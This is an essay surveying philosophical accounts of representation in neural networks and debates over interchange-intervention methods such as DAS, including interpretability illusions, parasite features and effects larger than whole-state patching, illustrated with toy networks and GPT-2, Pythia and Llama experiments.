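An interchange intervention is less helpful here. Suppose the source is the trial with the cross and the star, and the base is a trial with two crosses and two smiling faces. The source shapes differ, so the algorithm predicts "different" after the swap, but the network outputs "same". The swap counts as a failure even though the later layers used the state correctly. Harding explains that a swap shows what the output would have been with the state from another input, but to detect an error we need to know what the output would have been with the correct state. The two are the same only if the source state is accurate, and the inputs don't guarantee that.

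Her example is the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". Suppose BERT judges it ungrammatical, and someone proposes that a hidden state misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb. If that explanation is right, changing the state to indicate that "waltzes" is a noun should make BERT more likely to judge the sentence grammatical.

### Whether a content has to be capable of error

Whether the flawed network's state is in error depends on which property we test for. Geiger and colleagues accept that a state like this is in error only if we prefer the simple algorithm to one with the exception built in. Harding's correction test still requires us to make this choice, because we have to name the property before we can correct the state.

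*Use and usability* (2026) describes two other sources for a standard of correctness. One is the system's task or goal. If the network is supposed to compare shapes, a state that makes it treat a cross and a star as the same is mistaken. The other is the format that the rest of the system can use. If later processes can read only what a linear decoder can read, we may count the errors that even the best linear decoder makes as misrepresentations. This standard would matter in the networks that Sutter and colleagues studied, whose hidden states retained faint traces of the individual objects. A flexible enough decoder could use those traces to avoid an error that a linear decoder would make.

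Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, rejects the misrepresentation condition. He does not want to make representation too easy, though. He quotes a complaint by William Ramsey, one of the philosophers behind Network A, that machine-learning researchers call almost anything that mediates between input and output a representation. Yetman proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent a feature:

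- The state carries information about the feature.
- The system can exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in the circumstances.
- The state plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Harding's third condition draws on the idea that correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure. Yetman replies with the example of a map of Toronto. If he lines up the compass on the map backwards, he will reliably get lost even though the map is accurate. And a driver who keeps to the highways will do as well with a map that gets everything except the highways wrong as with a perfect one. Accuracy alone therefore explains neither success nor failure, since the result also depends on how the system uses the representation.

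These cases weaken the reason for the condition more than the condition itself. Harding requires only that error be possible, and the highway map easily meets that requirement because it misrepresents the side streets. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) treats the possibility of error less as something that fixes a state's content than as something any adequate theory of content must allow for. This seems right. A theory on which no state could be wrong would not be a theory of representation, but an experimenter need not observe a particular state in error before assigning it a content.

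Yetman also disagrees with Harding on a point that matters more in practice. Harding's conditions apply relative to a task, so a state might represent a property in one task and not in another. Yetman objects that a map of Toronto explains how its owner gets between any two points in the city, not only from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. By the same reasoning, a state that represents "the shapes are the same" should help explain what a network does in every task where it matters whether the shapes match.

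Robustness also helps rule out the explanation that a network has only memorised a table of inputs and outputs. Yetman's main example is Othello-GPT, a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no information about the board or the rules. They trained one version on data that excluded a quarter of the possible games. On ordinary games, 99.98 percent of its moves were legal, about as many as for the version trained on complete data. A table of memorised games could not explain this. Yetman adds that such success does not prove that the model uses representations, so he also defends intervention tests.

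### One cause behind many performances

The idea that one item of knowledge should explain many performances is older than work on language models. In 1970 the philosopher W. V. Quine asked what could make it true that a speaker follows one set of grammatical rules rather than another, if she cannot state any and several sets describe her behaviour equally well. Gareth Evans gave an answer in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981).

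Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine into 100 sentences. One theory of the language gives each sentence its own axiom, for 100 in total. Another has an axiom for each name, one for each predicate, and one for combining them, for a total of 21. Both theories assign the same meanings to the 100 sentences, and a competent speaker conforms to both. According to Evans, she tacitly knows the second theory if one underlying state helps explain her understanding of all ten sentences that contain a given name, and likewise for each predicate.

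Researchers can observe this difference. A speaker who knows the language word by word may lose all ten sentences containing a certain name at once after a brain injury. If she learns a new name from one or two sentences, she will also understand it in the others. A speaker who has memorised 100 separate meanings should show neither pattern.

Evans did not think that such states are beliefs. A rat that has learned to avoid a poisonous food has a state that serves only to make it avoid that food, whereas a person who believes that the food is poisonous can use this belief to avoid it, warn a friend or kill an enemy. Being the common cause of a family of performances is therefore not enough to make a state a belief as common sense conceives it, even if the state is as functionally discrete as Ramsey and colleagues required.

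Martin Davies turned Evans's answer into a general definition in papers of 1989 and 1990. On his account, a system tacitly knows a theory if the causes of its behaviour mirror the theory's derivations. Wherever the theory derives several results from one rule, a single component of the system, which Davies calls a "causal common factor", must contribute to all the corresponding performances. The system does not need to have the rule written down anywhere.

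*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding 2025) applies the account to language models. Budding illustrates it with a small imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". If the network tacitly knows that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, one internal process handles every sentence about the tower's location, whatever its wording. Changing that process should change all of those answers and no others. A network that has memorised each sentence separately may give the same answers, but changing one of its processes affects only one answer.

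Davies doubted that networks with distributed representations could meet his definition. For a single process to handle every sentence about coffee, all those sentences must share a property that triggers it. In a symbolic system, that property is the symbol for coffee. But in a network, the pattern of activity for "coffee" may differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the sentences may have no single pattern in common. Language models place words with similar meanings close together in activation space, and Budding replies that this closeness is enough to send them through the same process, even if their patterns differ.

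Budding's main evidence is an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) on GPT-J, an early open language model. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and corrupted the activations for the tower until the model no longer answered "Paris". Then they restored activations in different places to see which brought the answer back. Restoring those in the feed-forward blocks of the middle layers was especially effective. They then edited the weights of one such block to associate the tower with a different city. The edited model usually gave the new city for reworded prompts as well, and its answers to unrelated questions mostly stayed the same. Budding takes this as preliminary evidence that the block acts as a common cause. Because the researchers changed weights and not just hidden states, the experiment bears more directly on lasting knowledge than most swaps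 do.

However, the edits did not always generalise to reworded prompts, and they sometimes changed unrelated answers. Budding also cites a later study by Peter Hase and colleagues, which found that edits worked about as well in places the restoration test had not picked out. The test may therefore not locate the common cause reliably, and several layers may do the same job.

Chalmers also reports that after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the prompt "Rome has a tower called" does not produce "the Eiffel Tower". The edited weights seem to be a common cause of answers to questions that start from the tower, but not of answers to questions that start from the city. A person who learned that the tower had moved to Rome could answer both. On Davies's account, then, the model has at most a narrower piece of knowledge than the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" suggests. The account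 lets us test the scope of the content by finding out which performances change together.

### Whether internal findings can support beliefs

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that current methods of looking inside language models are too fragile to show that the models have beliefs, desires or intentions. They think researchers should start with how a model behaves across many settings, and use internal methods to explain that behavior.

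Proponents of this view give two main reasons. The first is that researchers may project their own concepts onto a model. A probe trained on true and false statements may respond to truth, but also to what is reasonable or what experts widely believe, since these usually coincide. In Othello-GPT, probes give very different results depending on whether the researcher labels the tiles black and white or "mine" and "yours".

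The second reason is the difference between believing a claim and accepting it. Acceptance, in Michael Bratman's sense, is treating a claim as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A builder who wants to be sure of staying within budget might accept that costs will be high without believing it. Beliefs change with the evidence, whereas acceptance also depends on what is at stake. Either kind of state can guide behaviour, occur across several topics and fit with other states, so a probe that detects the content will not distinguish them. To tell them apart, researchers have to vary the evidence and the stakes and observe how the model responds. Friedman and Duede also suggest varying the model's training and instructions, the type of prompt, the tools it can use and how much of the earlier conversation it can see.

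They draw a parallel with research on weakly electric fish, which John Krakauer and colleagues discussed in 2017. Researchers had studied how these fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. When they watched the fish hunt, they realised that such signals are mostly used for communication and that prey produce much narrower ones. Tests with narrow signals then revealed a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed. An experimenter who swaps states on only one kind of prompt could likewise miss something.

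The first reason concerns content, but an experimenter can address it by choosing suitable inputs. For example, the experimenter can separate truth from reasonableness by using true statements that sound absurd. The second reason concerns attitudes, so it doesn't rule out that a state has a distinct content. "The shapes are the same" could be a judgement, a guess or a supposition made for the sake of argument, and a swap might succeed in all three cases.

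Chalmers wrote before Friedman and Duede, so he does not answer them directly, but his programme of propositional interpretability suggests a reply. He aims to explain AI systems in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as believing or wanting something to be the case. Concepts alone are not enough, since "kill" and "humans" could be active both in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". Attitudes matter as well, because a system that believes a war has begun is very different from one whose goal is to start a war. His long-term challenge is "thought logging", which means keeping a running record of a system's most important attitudes.

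Chalmers compares two ways of working out what a stranger believes and wants. Donald Davidson allowed the interpreter only facts about behaviour, while David Lewis allowed all the physical facts, including what happens inside the stranger's head. Chalmers favours Lewis's approach, and researchers come close to having all the physical facts about a neural network. They can run a model in any setting and record its hidden states each time, so they can vary the stakes and the evidence, as Friedman and Duede recommend, while observing the state that seems to carry the content.

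Researchers could also use the internal record to settle questions that behaviour leaves open. Suppose a model stops acting on a claim when the stakes go up. It may no longer represent the claim as true, or it may still represent it as true but require more certainty before acting. Its behaviour could be the same in both cases. If researchers have already found a direction that carries the claim, they can check whether the state along that direction changed.

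Chalmers also doubts that human categories will fit AI systems exactly. He proposes "generalised" propositional attitudes, which do not require a mind. Even a thermostat has them, since it represents the current temperature and aims at another. If a model's states fall somewhere between belief and acceptance, researchers can define a category that fits them better. If a model's answers depend on the wording of the question, it may lack a stable belief, much as people sometimes half-believe things.

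This reply rebuts the idea that internal evidence is the wrong kind of evidence, but it doesn't show that current methods are good enough. Chalmers himself says that probes need an independent record of what is true, which is easy to get for a board game but hard for most other subjects. Probes also don't obviously extend to goals. For now, Friedman and Duede seem right that nobody should attribute a belief to a model based only on a probe and one kind of prompt.

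The remaining disagreement is mostly about where to begin. Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods have a role, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that the contrast between studying mechanisms and studying behaviour is misleading. Unexpected answers in unusual cases and patterns in how a network fails can suggest which mechanism to look for, and interventions can then test the suggestion.

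### One direction under each account

Suppose an experimenter finds a direction in a trained network that passes an interchange test for "the shapes are the same", with high IIA on inputs that the search did not use. This already implies that the state carries information about the shapes, because a swapped value that did not vary with the source shapes could not make the output vary with them. The accounts differ on what else the experimenter has to show:

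| Account | What the swaps support | What the experimenter still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Geiger and colleagues | The direction has the content, relative to the algorithm tested | That this algorithm helps predict what the network does with new inputs |
| Harding | Information and, approximately, use | That the swap left other contents alone, and that correcting the state can repair a wrong answer |
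| Yetman | Information and a causal role | That the state supports robust behaviour wherever it matters whether the shapes match |
| Davies and Budding | The direction may be part of a common cause | That changing one component alters the whole family of answers and little else |
| Friedman and Duede | Very little about belief | How the network behaves across varied settings |
| Chalmers | Information and use, so good evidence of content | Which attitude the network has to that content |

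A change of task would show how these accounts differ. Suppose the swaps work perfectly when the network is asked whether the shapes are the same, but have no effect when it is asked how many different shapes there are. Harding could still say that the direction represents sameness in the first task, because her conditions are relative to a task. The direction would not meet Yetman's conditions, since the network's behaviour in the second task also depends on whether the shapes match. On Davies's account, the direction could be part of a real item of tacit knowledge that covers only the first kind of question.

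## Whether an intervention reveals a path the network uses or creates one

Arbitrary non-linear maps can fit an algorithm to almost any network, but linear searches such as DAS can also mislead. Swapping activations along one direction can produce the predicted output by putting the network into a state that no input produces. That state can affect the output through connections that normally contribute nothing, and the experimenter then mistakes a path created by the swap for one the network normally uses.

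### A direction that imitates the working unit

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network that outputs whatever number x it receives. It has three hidden units:

- h1 = x, but its weight to the output is 0.
- h2 = 0 for every input, and its weight to the output is 2.
- h3 = x, and its weight to the output is 1.

The output is 2·h2 + h3, which equals x. Only the third unit passes x to the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first unit causally disconnected, because it varies but does not affect the output. They call the second dormant, because it is connected to the output but never varies.

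If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and swapping the input's value should change the output from 1 to 5.

| What the experimenter swaps | New hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction h1 + h2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The direction h1 − h2 | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |
| h1 and h2 together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

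The surprising result is in the fourth row, which swaps the direction h1 + h2, with unit vector v = (0.71, 0.71, 0). The two hidden states differ by (4, 0, 4), which has a component of length 2.83 along v. The swap adds 2.83·v = (2, 2, 0) to the base, and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The difference along v comes from h1, but the swap changes the output through h2, while h3 keeps its old value of 1. The same calculation works for any two inputs, so this direction has an IIA of 100 percent.

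The last two rows show why swapping more of the state has less effect. In a normal run, h1 + h2 and h1 − h2 make equal and opposite contributions to the output, which cancel. Swapping along only one of them changes its contribution but not the other's, so they no longer cancel.

### The test for an illusion, and GPT-2

To see whether this happens in language models, Makelov and colleagues look at feed-forward blocks, whose activations affect the rest of the model only through a set of output weights. Any direction in those activations is the sum of a part in the null space of the output weights, which has no effect on the rest of the model, and a part that can affect it. The researchers swap activations along the full direction and then along the second part alone. If most of the effect disappears with the second swap, they suspect an illusion.

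They applied the test to GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, in which the model has to name the person who receives something. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model does this. Four attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) in layers 7 and 8 detect whether the giver, whose name appears twice, came first or second. They add the result to the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output. Heads in layers 9 to 11 read it and copy the other name. The feed-forward block of layer 8 lies between the two groups but seemed to contribute almost nothing. It has 3,072 activations and only 768 outputs, so there are at least 2,304 dimensions along which its activations can change without affecting its output.

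Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on this block and on the residual stream just after it, looking for a single direction that encodes which name came first. They tested the results on names, objects, places and a sentence template that the search had not used. The first column of figures shows how much the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds, fell on average. At 100 percent the model favors neither name, and above 100 percent it favors the wrong one.

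| Swap | Loss of preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the feed-forward block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its readable part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The part of it that the later heads can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Most of the effect in the block depended on the part that the output weights ignore, whereas the residual-stream direction hardly needed its ignored part. (Swapping the block's entire state slightly strengthened the right answer.)

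Makelov and colleagues also examined what the components wrote to the residual stream. In normal runs, the block's output along the direction that matters to the later heads differed only slightly between the two name orders. After the swap, the difference was large and reversed. By contrast, the four heads Wang and colleagues had identified were the only heads whose contribution to the learned residual-stream direction depended on the name order. That direction also resembled one that Makelov and colleagues had separately calculated from the later heads' attention, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

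Another control used a feed-forward block with random weights. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on the random block's activations, swapped activations along the direction it found, and added the resulting change in the block's output to the real block's output. This reduced the preference for the right name more than swapping along the direction found in the trained block. The random block had learned nothing about names, so the effect must depend on the block's position in the network. Its activations vary with whatever is in the residual stream, and its output weights can write to almost any direction there. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect to find such directions in any feed-forward block that lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

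They found similar directions for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL, such as one that makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They also showed that, in layers 20 to 35, Kevin Meng and colleagues' weight edits are roughly equivalent to intervening along one direction. That intervention had almost no effect when they removed the part of the direction that the output weights ignore. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that does not store the fact, which would explain why Peter Hase and colleagues found that the choice of layer made little difference. This also weakens the case Budding builds on these edits, because a successful edit may create a common cause instead of finding one.

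Geiger, who co-invented DAS, joined as a co-author for the published version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). That version adds that the effect seems to be strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

### The reply: directions that later layers ignore

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as discoveries about distributed representations.

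Wu and colleagues first apply the test to h3, the unit that carries the number in the small network. Its direction is (0, 0, 1), and the output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the readable part of its direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2) and the ignored part is (0, −0.4, 0.8). When they put only the readable part into the swap formula, the output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20 percent of the effect remains, so the test would reject h3 even though it is the one unit the network uses to carry the number.

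However, the 20 percent comes from using the readable part without rescaling it. The formula for a swap along a line needs a vector of length 1, and the readable part is shorter than that. Makelov and colleagues describe their test as a swap along the line that the readable part spans, which requires rescaling it. After rescaling, the output is 5 and h3 keeps its full effect. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the result for h3 worse, but the calculation shows that it makes the result better.

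This does not fix the test, because h1 + h2 also passes it. The network has a single output, so the readable part of every direction lies along the same line, (0, 2, 1), and a swap along that line always gives 5. Without rescaling, h1 + h2 keeps 40 percent of its effect, which is more than h3 keeps. With or without rescaling, the test cannot pick out the suspicious direction in the network that Makelov and colleagues built to illustrate such a direction.

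Wu and colleagues also give a general reason why a direction that the network uses may have a large ignored part. A network's inputs produce only some of its possible hidden states, a set they call the data-induced submanifold. In the small network, this is the line through (1, 0, 1), but the output depends only on the component along (0, 2, 1). Only a tenth of the variation in the hidden state (measured by squared length) lies along that second direction, yet the network computes its answer perfectly. Earlier layers determine how the hidden states vary, later weights determine which variation affects the output, and the two need not align. In a block whose output weights ignore three quarters of the dimensions, a direction that follows the natural variation will usually lie partly in the ignored ones.

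They add that a network can have more than one correct description. Described in terms of h1 + h2, h1 − h2 and h3, the small network computes x − x + x. It copies its input in two ways and subtracts one copy, so we could regard either positive term as the one that carries the number. Makelov and colleagues had made a similar observation. They rotated the axes so that the first one is h1 + h2:

| Axis | Value for input x | Weight to the output | Role |
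|---|---|---|---|
| d1 = (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 0.71·x | 1.41 | carries the number |
| d2 = (−1, 1, −2)/√6 | −1.22·x | 0 | disconnected |
| d3 = (−1, 1, 1)/√3 | 0 | 1.73 | dormant |

In this description, h3 mixes a disconnected direction, d2, and a dormant one, d3. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in such a small network. They rely on real models, where the boundaries between attention heads and feed-forward blocks give some reason to prefer one description.

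Finally, Wu and colleagues dispute the evidence from language models. The learned direction in GPT-2's feed-forward block flipped only 4.2 percent of answers, although the model gets about 91.6 percent of the original sentences right. They regard this as a failed search. Their own run gave an IIA of 4 percent in the block and 70 percent in the residual stream. They also warn that measuring loss of preference can mislead. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, about half of the preference is gone, but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure, arguing that several components usually share a signal, so one can matter even if it can't flip the answer by itself.

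The directions for facts changed the answers, but Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues say that such a search tests only the trivial algorithm "return the source's answer", and that its result would probably not generalize to other facts.

### Whether leaving the natural states does harm

Makelov and colleagues have shown that a swap can give the right output every time without using the connections that normally produce it, and that DAS can find an effective direction in a block that has learned nothing. Wu and colleagues have shown that a direction is not spurious just because the network ignores part of it. They are also right that neither of the two GPT-2 experiments is a case in which DAS, trained on many examples and tested on new ones, gave a high IIA for a content that the network lacked.

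Another possible warning sign is that the swap produces an unnatural state, but Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that this is hard to avoid. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1. If we take the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. They prove that swapping coordinates exhaustively produces states outside the natural set unless that set is an axis-aligned box. They also measured such departures for three common methods, including Boundless DAS.

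Even swapping h3 in the small network produces the state (1, 0, 5), which no input produces. Wu and colleagues say that interchange interventions stay on the data-induced submanifold by construction, but this is true only of the states that supply the values, not of the resulting state.

Grant and colleagues argue that the harm depends on what the experimenter claims. A departure is harmless to claims about a computation if it doesn't affect that computation. It can be pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or changes behaviour that the experimenter isn't measuring. In the small network, the swapped states (1, 0, 5) and (3, 2, 1) differ from the natural state (5, 0, 5) only in ways that don't affect the output, so neither would mislead anyone about the output as a whole. But (3, 2, 1) would mislead someone who wanted to know which unit carries the number, because part of its signal passes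 through h2, which is inactive in every normal run.

They also repeated the Alpaca price experiment with a penalty that kept swapped states closer to natural ones. The accuracy stayed the same, so the high scores in that experiment probably do not depend on very unnatural states.

### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues describe a broader problem that can arise even when the swapped state is natural. It requires a discriminative direction, which separates inputs with some property from those without it, and a steering direction, which predictably changes the output when an experimenter pushes the state along it. If a linear map uses the first direction to drive the second, although the network itself does not connect them, the result is a parasite feature.

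Their example is a language model that knows English grammar. It continues "The man" with "he" and "The woman" with "she", and "The key" with "is" and "The keys" with "are". An absurd rule would instead make the verb depend on the subject's gender, so that "The man next to the counter" takes "is" and "The woman next to the counter" takes "are".

Suppose we add one unit, g, to the model. It is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones, and it has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. Let n be the state's position along the direction that controls the verb. For simplicity, say that n is −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones, and that the model chooses "is" when n is negative and "are" when it is positive. We can recode the pair (g, n) with an invertible linear map, p = g and q = n − g, and swap only p:

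| Run | (g, n) | (p, q) | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The man" | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) | is |
| "The woman" | (1, −1) | (1, −2) | is |
| "The man" with p from "The woman" | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | are |
| "The woman" with p from "The man" | (−1, −3) | (−1, −2) | is |

Swapping gender now seems to control the verb. The state in the third row, (1, 1), is the one "The women" would produce, so it would pass a check for unnatural states.

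However, the model fails some tests for the absurd rule. If both base and source are "The woman", the rule predicts "are", but the swap changes nothing and the model still answers "is", so the model's ordinary behaviour already contradicts the rule. Sutter and colleagues trained swaps between subjects of the same gender to leave the verb's odds unchanged. The swaps therefore imitate the effect of changing the gender.

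In general, swapping one coordinate under a linear map changes the hidden state as follows:

h_new = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] · w

The map reads the difference between source and base along r and writes it along w. The two directions can differ as long as r · w = 1. In the example, r is (1, 0) and w is (1, 1). Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable map exists if the two groups of inputs are far enough apart along the discriminative direction relative to the spread within each group. The difference between the groups must then push every state across the boundary between outputs, while differences within a group must push none.

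### Verb agreement and two-digit addition

Sutter and colleagues tested two real models, one with the absurd rule and one with a content that researchers had seriously proposed:

| | Verb agreement | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| What the swap targets | the subject's gender | whether the ones digits add up to more than 9 |
| What it should change | the number of the verb | the tens digit |
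| Training pairs | 400 | 34,400 |
| Held-out test items | 50 pairs | 1,000 |

In the addition task, the base might be 27 + 64 = 91, which requires carrying a one, and the source 18 + 11 = 29, which does not. If the swap transfers "no carry" to the base, the model should answer 81. The algorithm comes from a benchmark for interpretability methods, but attempts to find the carry in Llama with rotations had failed.

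The maps were only slightly more flexible than the rotations in ordinary DAS. They rotated the whole hidden state and then applied an invertible linear map to just two of the coordinates, one of which was swapped. Their effects on held-out items were strong in both tasks, and clearly stronger than those of rotations.

That alone does not show that the features are parasitic, because a model might encode a content in a way that rotations miss. Sutter and colleagues therefore placed the state at points across the two-dimensional plane and recorded how the output changed. In both tasks, one diagonal separated the two groups of inputs and the other separated the outputs. All the original inputs lay in a middle region where the output did not change. As a control, they trained the same kind of map on genuine subject-verb agreement. There, the singular and plural inputs lay inside the regions for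 their own outputs, so moving the state from one group to the other also changed the output.

When Sutter and colleagues removed the plane from the hidden state, Llama's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Removing random planes left it at 99.12 percent on average. They note that models can sometimes compensate for a missing component, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that Llama does not need the plane.

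They then trained the maps to use the carry to change the answer by amounts from 1 to 9 instead of 10, and every amount worked with at least 96.6 percent accuracy. Carrying a one has nothing to do with adding 7, so the success at changing the answer by 10 is poor evidence that the direction encodes the carry. In a separate test on Llama, they made the topic of a sentence, food or entertainment, control whether the model called its sentiment positive or negative. On words that the search had not used, the swap raised the probability of the target label relative to the other about 37-fold.

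### How far the problem extends to rotations

The case against rotations is weaker. A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, so it cannot amplify what it reads. In the example with "The man" and "The woman", a swap along the line halfway between g and n adds (1, 1) to (−1, −1). The result, (0, 0), lies on the boundary between "is" and "are". If the two values of g were −3 and 3, the swap would add (3, 3) to (−3, −1), and the result, (0, 2), would give "are".

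Sutter and colleagues prove a second theorem, for rotations, with conditions of this kind. The inputs must be further apart along the discriminative direction, by some margin, than any of them is from the centre along the steering direction. Rotations can therefore have the same problem in principle, but they need a more favourable arrangement of states.

The results with other models are mixed. Scores measure, on a logarithmic scale, how far the swap shifted the odds towards the predicted verb. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best layer scored 2.0 with rotations and 2.8 with the more flexible maps. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map scored about 2.5, or roughly a twelvefold shift. A rotation that makes gender affect the verb this strongly probably isolates a parasite feature, but Sutter and colleagues leave the explanation open. Their clearest demonstrations use maps that go slightly beyond what DAS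 normally allows.

### What makes two directions unrelated

Sutter and colleagues treat the 2023 illusion as a special case of parasite features. In the illusion, later layers ignore the direction that separates the inputs, and the direction that steers the output is dormant. A parasite feature doesn't require an ignored direction or a dormant one. For example, gender is a real content that the model uses to choose between "he" and "she", and the direction for verb number is active in ordinary sentences. Wu and colleagues' reply defends only the use of ignored directions, so it doesn't resolve the problem. Makelov and colleagues' test could also miss parasite features, since it checks for reliance on an ignored part.

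The combination is spurious because the two directions are "causally independent", a term Sutter and colleagues admit they use informally. They offer two conditions that they think are generally sufficient for this independence, though not necessary. The first is that the directions concern unrelated features of the data, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number. The second is that the directions do not interact inside the model, so moving the state along the discriminative direction does not affect the boundary that the steering direction sets.

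An experimenter can check whether the verb is independent of gender without knowing anything about the model's mechanism. If replacing "man" with "woman" in many sentences never changes the verb, gender does not control the verb, unless several effects cancel exactly. This test is better evidence than the rules of grammar, which describe only what a competent model should do.

The same check cannot settle the question for addition, because the carry does affect the tens digit. Any model that adds correctly will respond to changes in the carry as the algorithm predicts, whether or not the learned direction is involved. The experimenter has to examine the model's internal states, and the map of the plane provides a way to test them. Moving the state from the region of inputs with a carry to the region of inputs without one did not change the answer, but moving between the two groups did change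 it in the control with genuine agreement. This comparison doesn't require knowing the model's algorithm in advance.

But the comparison depends on how the experimenter divides the learned direction into parts. In the small network, unit h3 looks like the genuine carrier of the number in the original description, but like a mixture of unrelated parts after the rotation to d1, d2 and d3. The right angle between the two diagonals is also weak evidence that they are independent, because a linear map that stretches the space can change the angles between directions.

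Evidence about how the rest of the network uses a direction depends less on this choice. Makelov and colleagues had such evidence for the residual stream, where they could identify the heads that wrote the name order and the heads that read it. They had to trust the boundaries between components, but not assume that the content was there. For addition, it is not yet known whether the components that add the ones digits write to the learned direction in normal runs, or whether those that set the tens digit read from it. Until it is, the tests with other amounts are the best reason to doubt that this direction encodes the carry. Llama may still represent the carry in some other form, possibly a non-linear one, as Sutter and colleagues allow.

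## Whether an effect larger than the network's own counts as evidence

Swapping a learned direction often changes a network's output more than swapping the entire hidden state does. This matters because researchers often treat a larger change in the output as stronger evidence that a direction carries a content. In the GPT-2 experiment by Makelov and colleagues, swapping the whole residual stream flipped 54.8 percent of answers, while swapping one learned direction within it flipped 74.8 percent. This is odd because the whole state includes that direction along with everything else the source run had computed at that point.

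Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, ask whether such a surplus comes from the network or from the method. They compare it with the effect of whole-state patching, which replaces the entire hidden state at a site. Whole-state patching involves no learning, so it transfers only what the network itself computed there. They measure each effect as the change in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the source answer's probability to the base answer's. The total effect, T, is the change from replacing the whole input.

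Patching the whole state at the readout, the last hidden state before the output, has an effect of exactly T, because everything that affects the answer passes through that state. The same holds for patching every position of one layer. A single position usually carries only part of the effect, so its whole-state effect has to be measured.

### How a part can exceed the whole

Suppose the readout has two units, the log odds equal 3·h1 − 2·h2, and going from the base to the source raises both units by 1.

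| What the experimenter swaps | Change in (h1, h2) | Change in the log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Both units | (1, 1) | 1 |
| h1 | (1, 0) | 3 |
| h2 | (0, 1) | −2 |
| The direction h1 + h2 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| The direction h1 − h2 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The first unit has three times the effect of the whole state because the second unit pushes the output back.

In general, let Δ be the difference between the source and base states, and let w be the gradient, which gives the output's response to a small change in each coordinate. Swapping along a direction d of length 1 adds (d · Δ)·d to the base state, so the output changes by:

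effect of d = (w · d)(d · Δ)

If we split the space into directions at right angles, the components of Δ along them add up to Δ, so their effects add up to w · Δ, the effect of the whole state. One component's effect is therefore larger than the whole effect if and only if the effects of the other components add up to a negative number. This is exact if the output is a linear function of the state. Otherwise it is a first-order approximation that ignores the function's curvature.

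The last two rows of the table show that a negative part need not be a separate mechanism. They describe the same network with the axes rotated by 45 degrees, which makes the two parts contribute 1 and 0.

The largest effect available to a single direction depends on the angle θ between w and Δ:

largest effect / whole-state effect = ½(1 + 1/cos θ)

If w and Δ are parallel, a swap along a single direction cannot have a larger effect than swapping the whole state. When the angle between them is 60 degrees, the largest possible effect is 1.5 times the whole-state effect, and in the two-unit example, where the angle is about 79 degrees, it is 3.05 times. The direction that produces the largest effect lies halfway between Δ and w. A swap along either Δ or w gives exactly the whole-state effect.

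### The choice of training objective

DAS normally learns its direction by minimising cross-entropy, which falls whenever the source's answer becomes more probable and reaches zero only when that answer is certain. Whole-state patching usually leaves some uncertainty, so a direction with a larger effect can reduce the loss further. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared this objective with one that targets T by minimising the squared difference between T and the effect of a swap.

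They trained single directions at the readout of fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included grammar, sentiment, facts about cities and indirect object identification, giving 1,168 usable combinations of model and task. Training with cross-entropy produced an effect significantly above T in 1,103 of them, and the median for each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T. Training with the squared error from the same random directions produced effects that differed from T by a median of 3 percent.

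For tasks with two possible answers, the angle θ predicted the largest effect before any search, with a median error of 2.1 to 5.6 percent per model. This range excludes Gemma-2-9B, whose limit on final scores makes the approximation less accurate. The median angle was 79.7 degrees, so a direction could typically have about 3.3 times the whole-state effect.

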